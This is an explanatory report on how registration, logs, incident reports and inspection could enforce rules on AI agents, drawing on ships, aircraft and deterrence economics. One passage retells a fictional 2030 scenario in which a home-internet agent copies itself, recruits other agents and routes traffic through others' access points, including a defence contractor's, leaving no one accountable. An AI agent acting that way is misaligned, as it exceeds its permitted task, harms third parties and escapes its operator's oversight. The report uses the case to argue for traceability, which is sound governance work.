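# Registration, incident records and outside inspection as ways to enforce rules on AI systems

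## How registration, incident records and inspection enforce rules

Public authorities usually enforce safety rules on machines, and on the firms that run them, through registration, record-keeping and inspection. A register identifies each machine and names a person responsible for it. Records show what the machine did and what went wrong. Inspectors who do not work for the owner can examine the machine and, in many regulatory systems, order it taken out of operation. Ships, aircraft, cars and trading firms already operate under versions of this arrangement. Legislators and researchers are now applying it to AI, especially AI agents.

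### AI agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a payment account, so it can carry out tasks over many steps. Definitions differ on borderline cases. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted a system as an agent if it worked with little supervision, pursued broad goals by breaking them into smaller ones, could change things outside the conversation, and coped with vague instructions. In practice, they looked for systems that could make at least three tool calls without human help and had permission to write to a computer as well as read from it.

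An AI system's ability to act matters most for enforcement. A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only when somebody follows it, but an agent can do harm itself. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats the ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

OpenAI sells personal agents of this kind under the name Dots, in competition with Meta's Muse (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less. The agent looks up the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. That approval is the user's only decision, and the user need not have asked the agent to look.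 A Dot can also keep working on a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill, after the user has closed the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

The agent requesting the refund has a developer and an operator. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, here OpenAI. The operator is the person or organisation that started the agent and for whom it acts, here the owner of the television. Because the service runs through OpenAI, the company can keep records of what the agent did and cut off an account. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a few developers could in principle do the same for most of the commercial agents in that survey.

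Open-weight models are the main exception. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the models on their own machines. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. They add that release is irreversible and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Someone who runs an agent on one of these models at home may be the only person who knows the agent exists.

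### Registers, logs, reports and inspections

Registration puts a thing on an official list that ties it to an identifier and to a responsible person. An identifier can establish that an AI agent took part in some activity, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that registration should also connect the agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define the agent's authority.

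"Records" is a looser word that covers at least two things, logs and incident reports. A log is a continuous record of what a system did, kept whether or not anything goes wrong. If the refund agent sent a store fifty claims for televisions its user never bought, the log would hold each page the agent opened, each form it sent and the permission it relied on. Casper and Mindermann want logs detailed enough for an authorised person to reconstruct the whole chain of actions. An incident report is a notice to an authority that something went wrong, usually due within a fixed time. Here it might be half a page from the developer about the fifty claims, written before anybody knows the cause. The investigation comes later, when someone reads the log, questions the people involved and works out why the agent sent the claims.

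In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) also separate monitoring, reporting and analysis, and they find unsettled questions at every stage. There is no common definition of an AI incident. Some definitions cover only actual harm, while others include near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. There is also no agreement on what reports are for. A report could give enough detail to work out the cause or simply flag an event for a closer look, and these purposes need quite different forms.

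Even with a good log, people still need to report incidents, because somebody has to realise that the log is worth reading. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, even though the services had professional monitoring. Harm spread thinly over many strangers is even harder for a provider to see in its own data.

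In an inspection, someone who does not answer to a system's owner examines the system, its records or its premises. Detention is an order that stops a thing from operating until its owner fixes the faults. The equivalent for software is suspension or withdrawal from the market.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

In *Crime and punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) gave the standard account of why enforcement changes behaviour. In his account, the authorities choose how much to spend on police and courts, which helps determine the probability that they discover an offence and convict the offender. They also choose the size and form of the punishment. The essay, reprinted in *Essays in the Economics of Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), covers tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as murder and robbery, so its reasoning extends fairly easily to a firm deciding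 whether to skip a safeguard.

In Becker's model a person offends when the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write *Y* for the gain from the offence, *f* for the punishment in money terms, *p* for the probability of conviction and *U* for the value the offender places on money. The expected value of offending is then

*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*).

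For a firm that cares only about average profit, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*, so the rule deters the firm when the expected penalty *pf* is larger than *Y*.

Becker's single probability hides several steps, and the tools work on different ones. It helps to split it:

**expected penalty = chance that someone notices the breach and traces it to the firm × chance that the authority can then prove it × chance that a penalty then follows × size of the penalty**

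Take an invented firm that saves $400,000 by skipping a safeguard and faces a penalty of $1 million.

| Situation | Noticed and traced | Proved | Penalty follows | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tracing, weak records | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $120,000 |
| Better records only | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $216,000 |
| Better tracing only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $360,000 |
| Better tracing and records | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $648,000 |

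The statutory penalty is the same in every row and well above the $400,000 saving, but skipping the safeguard loses money on average only in the last row. Tripling the chance of tracing the breach brings the average penalty most of the way to $400,000, but skipping the safeguard still saves money because half the traced cases fail for lack of proof.

Raising the fine would save the expense of registers and inspectors, but it may not work, because a firm cannot pay more than it has and, as Becker suggested, judges and juries might refuse to convict. With the chances in the first row, any penalty above about $3.3 million would be enough to deter a violation. Becker recognized that if offenders care only about averages, the cheapest policy in theory is a tiny chance of conviction and an enormous punishment.

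Some evidence also suggests that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in US states, in which offences fell as either the chance of conviction or the punishment rose, and the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. In his model, that pattern implies that offenders like risk. But those studies concern offenders such as burglars and car thieves. The evidence does not settle whether companies respond the same way, and a cautious board might respond more to the size of the fine.

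### What each tool changes

Registration mainly raises the chance that a breach is detected and traced, because it links something that did damage to a person who must answer for it. It can also make a penalty more likely if the register requires a person within reach of the courts. Incident reports help reveal breaches, while logs mostly help prove them by turning a suspicion into evidence. An inspector can do both, by finding breaches that no one reported and collecting proof on the spot. Whether a penalty follows a proven case depends largely on the authority's budget and willingness to act, which none of these tools can supply.

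There is some direct evidence that mandatory reporting reduces harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research on US states that required firms to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Wei and Heim offer deterrence of careless practices as a possible reason.

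Because the chances multiply, the expected penalty is small if any one of them is near zero, even when the others are high. If proof and punishment are as likely as in the last row of the table, but the chance of tracing a breach is one in a hundred, the expected penalty is $7,200. The fine would have to exceed $55 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the saving.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe how AI agents could produce that situation. In their fictional story, set in 2030, a man lets an agent speed up his home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later federal investigators visit him because his network has been connecting through nearby access points, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. Some of the agents that probed the access points no longer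 exist, and nobody will admit responsibility for the one that approved the routing. Real agents can also copy themselves, split up a task and disappear. Arbel and colleagues call connecting each action to a human "thin" identification, and they regard it as a necessary first step whenever a human ought to be liable.

Each tool works only under certain conditions. Registration requires that the registered thing remain identifiable and that somebody check its number. Logs need protection from tampering by the people they might incriminate. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) similarly says that incident reports on agents should ideally resist tampering, or at least reveal it, but leaves open what a report must contain. Inspectors need access and enough expertise to understand what they find. Ships, aircraft, cars and trading systems meet these conditions to very different degrees. A tool's success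 in one of those sectors is a reason to expect success with AI agents only to the extent that the agents meet the same conditions.

### Punishing and learning

The formula treats a record as evidence against someone. Records are also used to find out why things go wrong so that they go wrong less often. The two uses conflict because a pilot or engineer who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that a single system rarely serves both uses.

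The most information would be lost about near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Most of what could be learned came from events that no victim would have complained about. Reporting is therefore commonly compulsory for grave harm and voluntary, often confidential, for everything else. Some sectors, such as aviation, add no-blame investigations, which look for causes and are kept separate from punishment. A promise not to punish what a report reveals sets the third chance in the formula to zero for that report. The authority gives up some deterrence in return for information it would not otherwise have.

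Compulsory reporting is itself a rule that a firm can gain by breaking or reading narrowly. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data. According to the same research, firms then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key, and complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed the gap.

### Why detention is different

An owner pays a fine only after someone has traced the breach, proved it and won the case, which may never happen. Detention skips most of these steps. When an inspector finds a fault, the machine stops and the owner starts losing money the same day, without a trial.

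In the earlier example, a firm saved $400,000 by leaving out a safeguard. Suppose an inspector has an even chance of finding the fault, and can then order the firm to stop operating until it is fixed. If the stoppage lasts ten days and costs $50,000 a day, a firm that is caught loses $500,000 and must also spend $400,000 on the safeguard. Its expected cost is half of that $900,000 total, or $450,000, so complying is cheaper. The stoppage alone would have an expected cost of only $250,000, which is not enough to deter the firm.

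Detention also prevents harm while it lasts, even if the threat of punishment does not deter the owner. Becker made the same point about prison, where inmates cannot repeat their offences as they could after a fine. He also gave the main reason to use such penalties sparingly, which is that a fine transfers money and costs society little beyond collection, whereas imprisonment uses up resources and destroys earnings. Shutting down a machine is more like imprisonment, because its customers lose along with its owner, and a mistaken order does as much damage as a correct one.

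All of this works only if the authority can reach what it wants to stop. A port official can hold a ship at the quay, and a regulator with the necessary powers can order a developer to suspend a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The regulator may also be able to turn to a gatekeeper, a firm or authority whose refusal stops an agent from running or transacting, such as a cloud host or a payment network. But if copies of an open-weight model are on private machines, the regulator may have no one to send the order to.

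## Ships: registers, oil record books and detention in port

On the high seas, generally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. A ship gets its flag by registration, so registration determines which government must enforce the rules aboard. When the ship enters another country's port, officials there can read its records, inspect it and detain it.

### The flag state and the IMO number

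The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets out the duties of flag states. Under Article 91, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, provided there is a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Article 94 adds a long list of duties (reprinted almost in full in Özçayir, 2008, *The Use Of Port State Control In Maritime Industry*). The state must keep a register of its ships' names and particulars. It must have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, and make sure a qualified master is in charge. When an accident on the high seas kills or seriously injures another country's nationals, the flag state must hold an inquiry.

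One government therefore handles registration, inspection and investigation. If it does this work badly, Article 94 lets other states do little more than report the facts to the flag state, which must then look into its own failings.

A ship keeps the same International Maritime Organization (IMO) number when its owners sell, rename or re-register it, sometimes several times in a year. IMO, the UN agency for shipping, adopted the numbering scheme, and the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS) makes it compulsory for most merchant ships on international voyages. The owner must mark the number permanently on the ship, so an inspector can check it against the ship's documents. A parallel scheme gives numbers to companies and registered owners, according to IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*.

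The last of the seven digits is a check on the other six. For the tanker *Soufia 1*, number 9273052, the first six digits are multiplied by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 in turn and the results added: 63 + 12 + 35 + 12 + 0 + 10 = 132. The last digit of the total, 2, matches the last digit of the ship's number. This check catches a clerk's mistake but not fraud, since anyone can work out a number that passes or copy one from another ship.

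### The oil record book

Water and leaked oil collect at the bottom of a ship's engine room, and the crew has to get rid of the mixture. MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, allows them to pump it into the sea only after filtering equipment has cut the oil to 15 parts per million. Otherwise they must keep it aboard until they can pay someone ashore to take it. Crews can avoid the cost of filtering and disposal with a length of hose that bypasses the filter (engineers call it a "magic pipe") and costs almost nothing.

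Evidence of who dumped what rarely survives at sea, so MARPOL relies on a log. Every ship of 400 gross tonnage or more, and every oil tanker of 150 or more, must carry an oil record book. The crew records each transfer, discharge and disposal of oily waste, and each breakdown of the oil filtering equipment. The officer in charge signs each entry, the master signs each completed page, and the ship keeps the book for three years after the last entry. Officials of any member state may read and copy the book while the ship is in that state's port.

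The crew could falsify the oil record book to protect themselves, but its entries have to agree with other evidence aboard. If the book shows 30 tonnes of waste going into a tank that holds 20, or a filter running on days when it was in pieces, an inspector can tell the book is wrong without having witnessed any dumping.

### False books in American ports

If a tanker registered in Liberia dumps oily waste in the middle of the Atlantic and then docks in Texas, the United States cannot ordinarily prosecute the dumping, because it happened on a foreign ship outside American waters. But it can prosecute the ship's arrival with an oil record book that omits the discharge. American law treats entry into port as presentation of the ship's books to the Coast Guard. Ian Ralby, a maritime consultant writing in Diplomatic Courier (2026), compares this to the question on some entry forms about whether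 a visitor is a terrorist. Hardly anyone would answer yes, but a false no is itself an offence, committed at the border.

The leading case is *United States v. Jho*. Prosecutors charged the chief engineer of a foreign-flagged tanker with failing to maintain an accurate oil record book while the ship was in American waters. The trial judge dismissed those charges on the ground that any false entries were made before the ship arrived. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reinstated them, holding that the duty to "maintain" the book requires a ship to enter port with one that is at least not knowingly false. The court noted that a crew could otherwise escape the rule by falsifying the whole book just before crossing into American waters. It also rejected the defence's argument that such matters belong to the flag state, because a country keeps its ordinary power to enforce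 its own laws in its own ports.

The method later led to a $40 million penalty. In August 2013 engineers on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* used a magic pipe to discharge about 4,200 gallons of oily waste off the coast of England. At the same time they ran clean seawater through the ship's monitoring equipment to create a digital record of a lawful discharge. A newly hired engineer told the British authorities and left the ship at Southampton. The British passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard, which examined the ship when it reached New York. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to plead guilty to seven felony charges and pay the $40 million, then the largest criminal penalty for deliberate pollution from a ship. The judge awarded the engineer $1 million.

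American law lets a court pay up to half of the fine to the person whose information led to the conviction, which gives every junior engineer a reason to photograph the pipe. This reward strengthens deterrence by raising the expected penalty, because it makes detection more likely. The false oil record book also raises the expected penalty by making the offence easier to prove.

A weakness of this approach is that it punishes the lie, so a crew that honestly recorded an illegal discharge on the high seas would leave American prosecutors with much less to charge. Article 218 of UNCLOS allows a port state to bring proceedings over the discharge itself, even one outside its waters, if the ship is in its port voluntarily and the evidence is good enough. Ralby overlooks this provision when he writes that only the flag state or the coastal state concerned can try the dumping. But the United States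 has never ratified UNCLOS, and evidence of a discharge in mid-ocean is hard to get.

### From risk score to release

Prosecutions like these are rare and slow. Countries more often use port state control, in which their officials inspect foreign ships in their ports. Port state control grew out of disappointment with flag states. Eight North Sea countries signed an agreement in The Hague in 1978, but just as it was about to take effect, the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* was wrecked off Brittany. Özçayir describes the public outcry that followed, which led fourteen countries to sign the stronger Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) in 1982. There are now nine regional agreements, and the United States runs its own system.

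Inspectors first choose which ships to board. The Paris MoU scores each ship by its type and age, its own history of faults, and the records of its flag, its operating company and the body that certified it. High-risk ships are due for inspection roughly every six months, and low-risk ships every two or three years. In the Asia-Pacific region, 41% of inspections in 2025 were of high-risk ships and 13% were of low-risk ships, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

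A flag's record enters the score through a piece of statistics. The Paris MoU takes 7% as the tolerable share of inspections that end in detention. A flag with *N* inspections over three years goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

*N* · 0.07 + 0.5 + 1.645 · √(*N* · 0.07 · 0.93).

The last term allows for chance, so that a small flag is not penalized for two or three unlucky inspections. Cameroon had 138 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives a limit of 15 detentions, but its ships were detained 44 times, according to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A similar formula with the signs reversed sets the limit for the white list. Norway had 23 detentions in 1,742 inspections and could have had up to 104 and stayed on that list.

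Once aboard, the inspector should at first check only that the ship's certificates and other documents are present and valid. According to IMO's *Port State Control*, a more detailed inspection requires "clear grounds", meaning reason to believe that the ship does not substantially match its certificates, or that the master or crew do not know essential procedures. Inspectors apply the same standards to ships whose flag state never joined the relevant convention, so an owner cannot avoid these standards by registering in a country that stayed out.

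In the detailed inspection, inspectors check equipment and watch the crew carry out drills. DNV's *Port State Control* (2026), a review by one of the societies that certify ships, lists faults that contributed to recent detentions. On one ship, the crew had repaired a smoke detector with rubber tape. On another, the emergency generator failed to take the load in a simulated blackout, even after several attempts. In one drill, a firefighter turned up without a helmet.

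The inspector records each fault and requires the crew to fix it, and most ships still sail on time. The port state detains a ship that would endanger people or the sea if it left. It reports the detention to IMO, and the flag state should then report what it did in response. Under Article 219 of UNCLOS, the port state must release the ship as soon as the owner has removed the cause. It may also let the ship go to the nearest suitable repair yard.

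Detained ships that were allowed to leave for a repair yard could once easily avoid the repairs. In May 1993 the Canadian Coast Guard detained the *San Marco*, a 25-year-old bulk carrier, for serious defects in its structure and its fire and life-saving equipment. Its insurer withdrew cover, and its classification society (a private body that surveys and certifies ships) withdrew its approval. Another society then inspected the ship, found it "well-maintained" and issued clean certificates. Canada could not compel repairs on the spot, so it let the ship leave Vancouver under tow without a crew. Soon after the ship left Canadian waters, somebody cut the tow, and a helicopter put a crew aboard. The ship kept trading until November, when it lost plating measuring 14 by 7 metres from both sides of a hold off South Africa. Özçayir presents the case as a failure by everyone except the port inspectors.

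Today an owner who tried this in Europe would risk losing access to every port in the region. Of the 45 bans that Paris MoU members imposed from 2023 to 2025, 11 were on ships that failed to call at the agreed repair yard. Another 33 followed repeated detentions.

### What a detention costs

RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg*, an analysis by a firm that sells ship inspections, reports more than 77,400 port inspections worldwide in 2025, of which 3.6% ended in detention, with an average loss of 5.6 days. Official figures make the inspection total and detention rate believable. The table combines the Paris and Tokyo reports with totals from the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) and, for the Black Sea, from IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

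| Authority, 2025 | Inspections | Detentions | Share detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo MOU | 35,546 | 1,255 | 3.53% |
| Paris MoU | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18% |
| U.S. Coast Guard | 8,999 | 77 | 0.85% |
| Black Sea MoU | 5,117 | about 347 | 6.78% |
| Together | 66,136 | about 2,370 | about 3.6% |

RightShip's figures do not exactly match the official totals. RightShip counts only cargo ships but covers more regions. Some countries also belong to two agreements, so adding the agreements' totals together may count an inspection twice. The 5.6 days is RightShip's own figure and cannot be checked against the official totals.

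Suppose a ship earns $20,000 a day. A detention of 5.6 days then costs its owner $112,000, and with a 3.6% chance of detention, the expected cost of an inspection is about $4,000. (RightShip assumes $15,000 a day, which gives about $3,000.) That would not deter an owner who could save $50,000 by neglecting the lifeboats.

But 3.6% is an average over good and bad ships. RightShip found that ships with eleven or more faults, at least one of them high-risk, had a 61% chance of detention. That makes the expected cost about $68,000 if inspectors come aboard, which outweighs the saving from neglect. If they board such a ship on only one visit in three, the expected cost drops to about $23,000 a visit, which is less than the saving. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on choosing the right ships to inspect, and the risk scores matter more than the size of the loss.

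In the same data, a ship with a single high-risk fault had only a 4.1% chance of detention, barely above the average. Detention seems to be a serious threat to owners who neglect the whole ship, but a weak one to an otherwise careful owner who skimps on one expensive item. Some of the worst owners are apparently not deterred either, since Tokyo MOU identified 52 ships in 2025 that its members had detained at least three times within twelve months.

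### Evidence that inspection works

In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) used Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001 to estimate that ships had 63% fewer faults at their next inspection. A ship's age, type and flag also made a difference. The drop is large, but inspections may not have caused all of it. Faults enter the data only when an inspector finds them, so there is no comparison group of uninspected ships. A ship in unusually bad shape at one inspection would probably look better at the next one anyway.

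Faults are also only a proxy for accidents. Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011), in *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, studied accidents directly, using more than half a million ship arrivals from 2002 to 2007 and inspections by the American and Australian authorities. They estimated how much an inspection improved a ship's chance of avoiding total loss and put a money value on that improvement. The average benefit was about $70,000 to $190,000 per inspection, but the median was only $20,000 to $45,000. The gap means a minority of risky ships accounts for much of the benefit, which fits the argument for targeting. However, the study was not an experiment, since authorities pick ships because they look risky, and a statistical model can adjust only for the risks it includes.

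The inspectors' own evidence is weaker. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* treats a falling casualty rate, and its strong correlation with the detention rate, as proof that the system works. Newer ships and better navigation equipment could lower both rates even if inspections had no effect. Detention rates are generally hard to interpret. The Paris MoU's rose from 4.03% in 2024 to 4.18% in 2025, which its report takes as a possible sign of declining standards, but better targeting of inspections would also raise the rate.

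Inspection probably makes the ships that call at port safer, though the size of the effect is uncertain. None of these studies covers ships that stay away.

### Flags of convenience and false flags

Because each state sets its own conditions for registration, some states, known as open registries, accept ships with no real connection to them. Critics call their flags "flags of convenience". Article 91's requirement of a "genuine link" has done little to restrain them. A 1986 UN convention would have defined the phrase more fully, but to take effect it needed 40 member states with a quarter of the world's tonnage, and only fifteen had joined by March 2020.

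Open registries can do well in port inspections. The three best-known, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, are all on the Paris MoU's white list. In 2025 inspectors detained 5.4% of Panama's ships, 4.7% of Liberia's and 3.3% of the Marshall Islands', against an average of 4.18%. Rates were far higher for some smaller flags, such as Cameroon (34.3%), Tanzania (28.2%) and Comoros (23.6%). Large registries with paying customers have a reason to stay off the black list, because a bad listing means more inspections for every ship they register.

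A more basic problem is the false flag, a claim to a registration that the state never granted or has already ended. IMO describes fraudsters who set up convincing websites, pose as a country's official registry and sell certificates. Some also send forged documents to IMO itself to obtain identification numbers. Countries with no international registry have discovered ships using their flags, according to an IMO statement in The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026).

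Lloyd's List counted 110 falsely flagged ships in IMO's database in March 2023 and 223 in January 2025. By November 2026 there were 587, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Some of the rise may come from better reporting, since the database changes only when somebody informs IMO, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

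Many of these ships belong to the shadow fleet, tankers with obscure ownership that carry sanctioned oil, much of it Russian. Crews may switch off the transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity and position, or make it transmit a false location. The Paris MoU notes that substandard ships can pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port, which puts them outside its inspection system.

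A navy that finds a ship without a valid flag may still be unable to detain it. On 1 December 2026, a Spanish boarding team from an EU naval force boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, photographed its documents, confirmed that it had no valid flag and let it sail on. The navy knew the ship's name and IMO number but lacked a clear power to detain it. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 of UNCLOS lets a warship check the nationality of a ship it suspects of having none, but does not automatically permit seizure for breaking sanctions.

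Britain has had trouble deciding what to do with the shadow fleet tanker *Smyrtos*, which marines boarded in the English Channel in June 2026. More than five months later, it was still anchored in Weymouth Bay with over 113,000 tonnes of Russian crude aboard, according to *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026). The government had not said who would pay to unload it, and residents were worried about a spill in the winter storms. Normal detention works partly because the owner wants the ship back and will pay to repair it. That pressure is weaker for an old tanker under sanctions, and the state may end up looking after the ship.

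Even so, detentions have changed shipowners' behaviour. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank, found that the number of shadow tankers under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June 2026, and it credits European detentions (*CREA: Europe is Getting Results With Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships*, The Maritime Executive, 2026). But many owners moved their ships to another flag. From January 2025 to June 2026, 107 ships joined the Russian register, 93 of them already under sanctions. One was the *Boracay*, which France had detained in September 2025. It was out of service for two months and reappeared in January as the *Phoenix*, flying the Russian flag.

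A Russian flag at least makes a state responsible for the ship. But other states can then no longer board it as stateless, and Russia wants the oil to move. In October 2026, sanctioned tankers still carried 69% of Russia's seaborne crude exports. An IMO number can connect the *Phoenix* to the *Boracay*, but that helps only an authority with the power and the will to act on it.

### Ships with nobody aboard

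All of these rules assume that a ship has people aboard. Article 94 requires each ship to be in the charge of a master and officers. The master signs the oil record book. If the crew cannot carry out a drill, an inspector may have clear grounds to look more closely. After France detained the *Boracay*, a court sentenced its captain in his absence.

Uncrewed ships, which run themselves or take commands from an operator on shore, fit these rules badly. IMO has been drafting a code for them, and in 2025 it planned to begin with a voluntary version and bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. Delegates working on the code agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be aboard. This keeps a person responsible for the ship, but the master may be in a control room in another country, where the port's inspectors have no right of entry. The U.S. Coast Guard issued instructions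 on overseeing unmanned and remotely controlled operations in June 2026.

Part of port state control would carry over easily to ships with no crew aboard. An official can still detain such a ship in port and test its pumps, and Tokyo MOU members already carry out some follow-up inspections remotely. To assess competence, inspectors would have to examine the control room and the software, which requires different expertise from checking fire doors.

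It is harder to judge whether an uncrewed ship's records would be more reliable. The ship would log its discharges automatically, with no engineer to write a false entry, but the *Caribbean Princess* engineers used clean seawater to defeat an automatic monitor. A new colleague exposed them by reporting the pipe, and an uncrewed ship would have nobody in the engine room to do that.

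## Aircraft and drones: registration marks, flight recorders and accident investigation

Port inspectors judge each ship on its own condition, but aviation authorities also have to deal with faults that hundreds of aircraft share, because manufacturers build many airliners to the same design. The authorities therefore approve the design separately from registering each aircraft.

### One design, many aircraft

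Before an airline can fly a new type of airliner, the aviation authority in the manufacturer's country examines the drawings, calculations and test flights. If satisfied, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness, which confirms that it matches the design and is fit to fly. Countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates based on minimum standards in *Annex 8* (2022), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation.

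Each aircraft also goes on a national register. The Boeing 737 that lost part of its fuselage near Portland, Oregon, in January 2024 was registered as N704AL. The N stands for the United States, and the full mark can be used to look up the aircraft's owner. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, an aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it and cannot validly be on two registers at once. An aircraft's marks change if it moves to another country's register, whereas a ship keeps its IMO number. The manufacturer's serial number stays the same, so an official accident notice gives the marks, the serial number and the model.

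Sometimes an aircraft's model matters more than its individual identity. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The sensor faults were specific to those two aircraft, but MCAS's reliance on a single sensor was part of the design, so every 737 MAX had the same weakness.

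After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the design, estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA acted on 13 March, citing satellite tracking data in which the two flights looked similar. Each order could name the design, so no authority had to inspect the nearly 400 aircraft in service. China and Europe could close their own airspace to the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA, which limited the damage a slow regulator in the manufacturer's country could do. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors.

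A manufacturing fault may affect only some of the copies. The part that blew out of N704AL was a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, and the four bolts that should have held it were missing. The design had a margin of safety. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, cites a Boeing review that found either of the two lower bolts alone would have kept the plug in place. Nobody knew at first how many other aircraft had the problem. The FAA grounded about 171 with the same kind of plug until their operators had inspected them, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Alaska and United had found faults on some of theirs.

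Thousands of AI agents can likewise run on one model. To find every agent with the same fault, a regulator would need a register that listed each agent's model version as well as the person responsible for that agent.

### What flight recorders keep

An airliner carries two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, radio calls, alarms and background noise. Investigators can work out engine speed from these sounds. Many aircraft also have a quick access recorder, which airlines use to monitor their own flights.

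A crash may kill everyone who could explain it and destroy the instruments they were reading. Flight recorders' memory is therefore kept in an armoured case that must withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Pilots do not write the entries, so they have less opportunity to falsify them than a ship's crew has with an oil record book.

The voice recorder is less reliable after an accident that everyone survives. It runs whenever the aircraft has power and records over its oldest audio. A violent crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the final two hours. After a safe landing, somebody has to remember to switch the recorder off before it records over the incident.

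On Alaska Airlines flight 1282, N704AL lost its door plug at about 14,800 feet. All 177 people aboard survived. Under the airline's manual, the crew was supposed to pull the recorder's circuit breaker once the aircraft was secure, but maintenance staff ended up pulling it, too late to save the audio of the blowout. The surviving recording began about 80 minutes after the blowout, when the aircraft had been on the ground for more than an hour.

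| Recorder | Minimum recording time | What investigators recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit voice recorder | 2 hours | Nothing from the flight |
| Flight data recorder | 25 hours | About 68 hours, including the flight |
| Quick access recorder | None required | About 32 hours, including the flight |

The captain and a flight attendant had been unable to talk to each other over the interphone. Without the missing audio, the NTSB could not establish why, so it could not tell whether the remedy was better equipment, procedures or training.

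In 2017, an Air Canada airliner at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to about 100 feet and passed over two other aircraft before climbing away. The cockpit voice recording was overwritten before the airline's officials understood how serious the event had been, according to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). After this incident, the NTSB recommended 25-hour voice recorders in October 2018. Overwriting has since harmed more than 20 NTSB investigations, many of them into near misses on runways.

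Europe had already required 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on large aircraft built since January 2021. The US Congress followed in May 2024, four months after the Alaska accident, with a law covering airliners built from May 2025. Airlines have until May 2030 to refit existing ones, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. Cost hardly explains the delay for new aircraft, since the FAA estimated the extra cost at no more than $5,209 each. The FAA estimated that refitting 23,273 aircraft at $25,000 each would cost about $582 million. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft that would need a recorder, which would lower the total to about $338 million at the same price.

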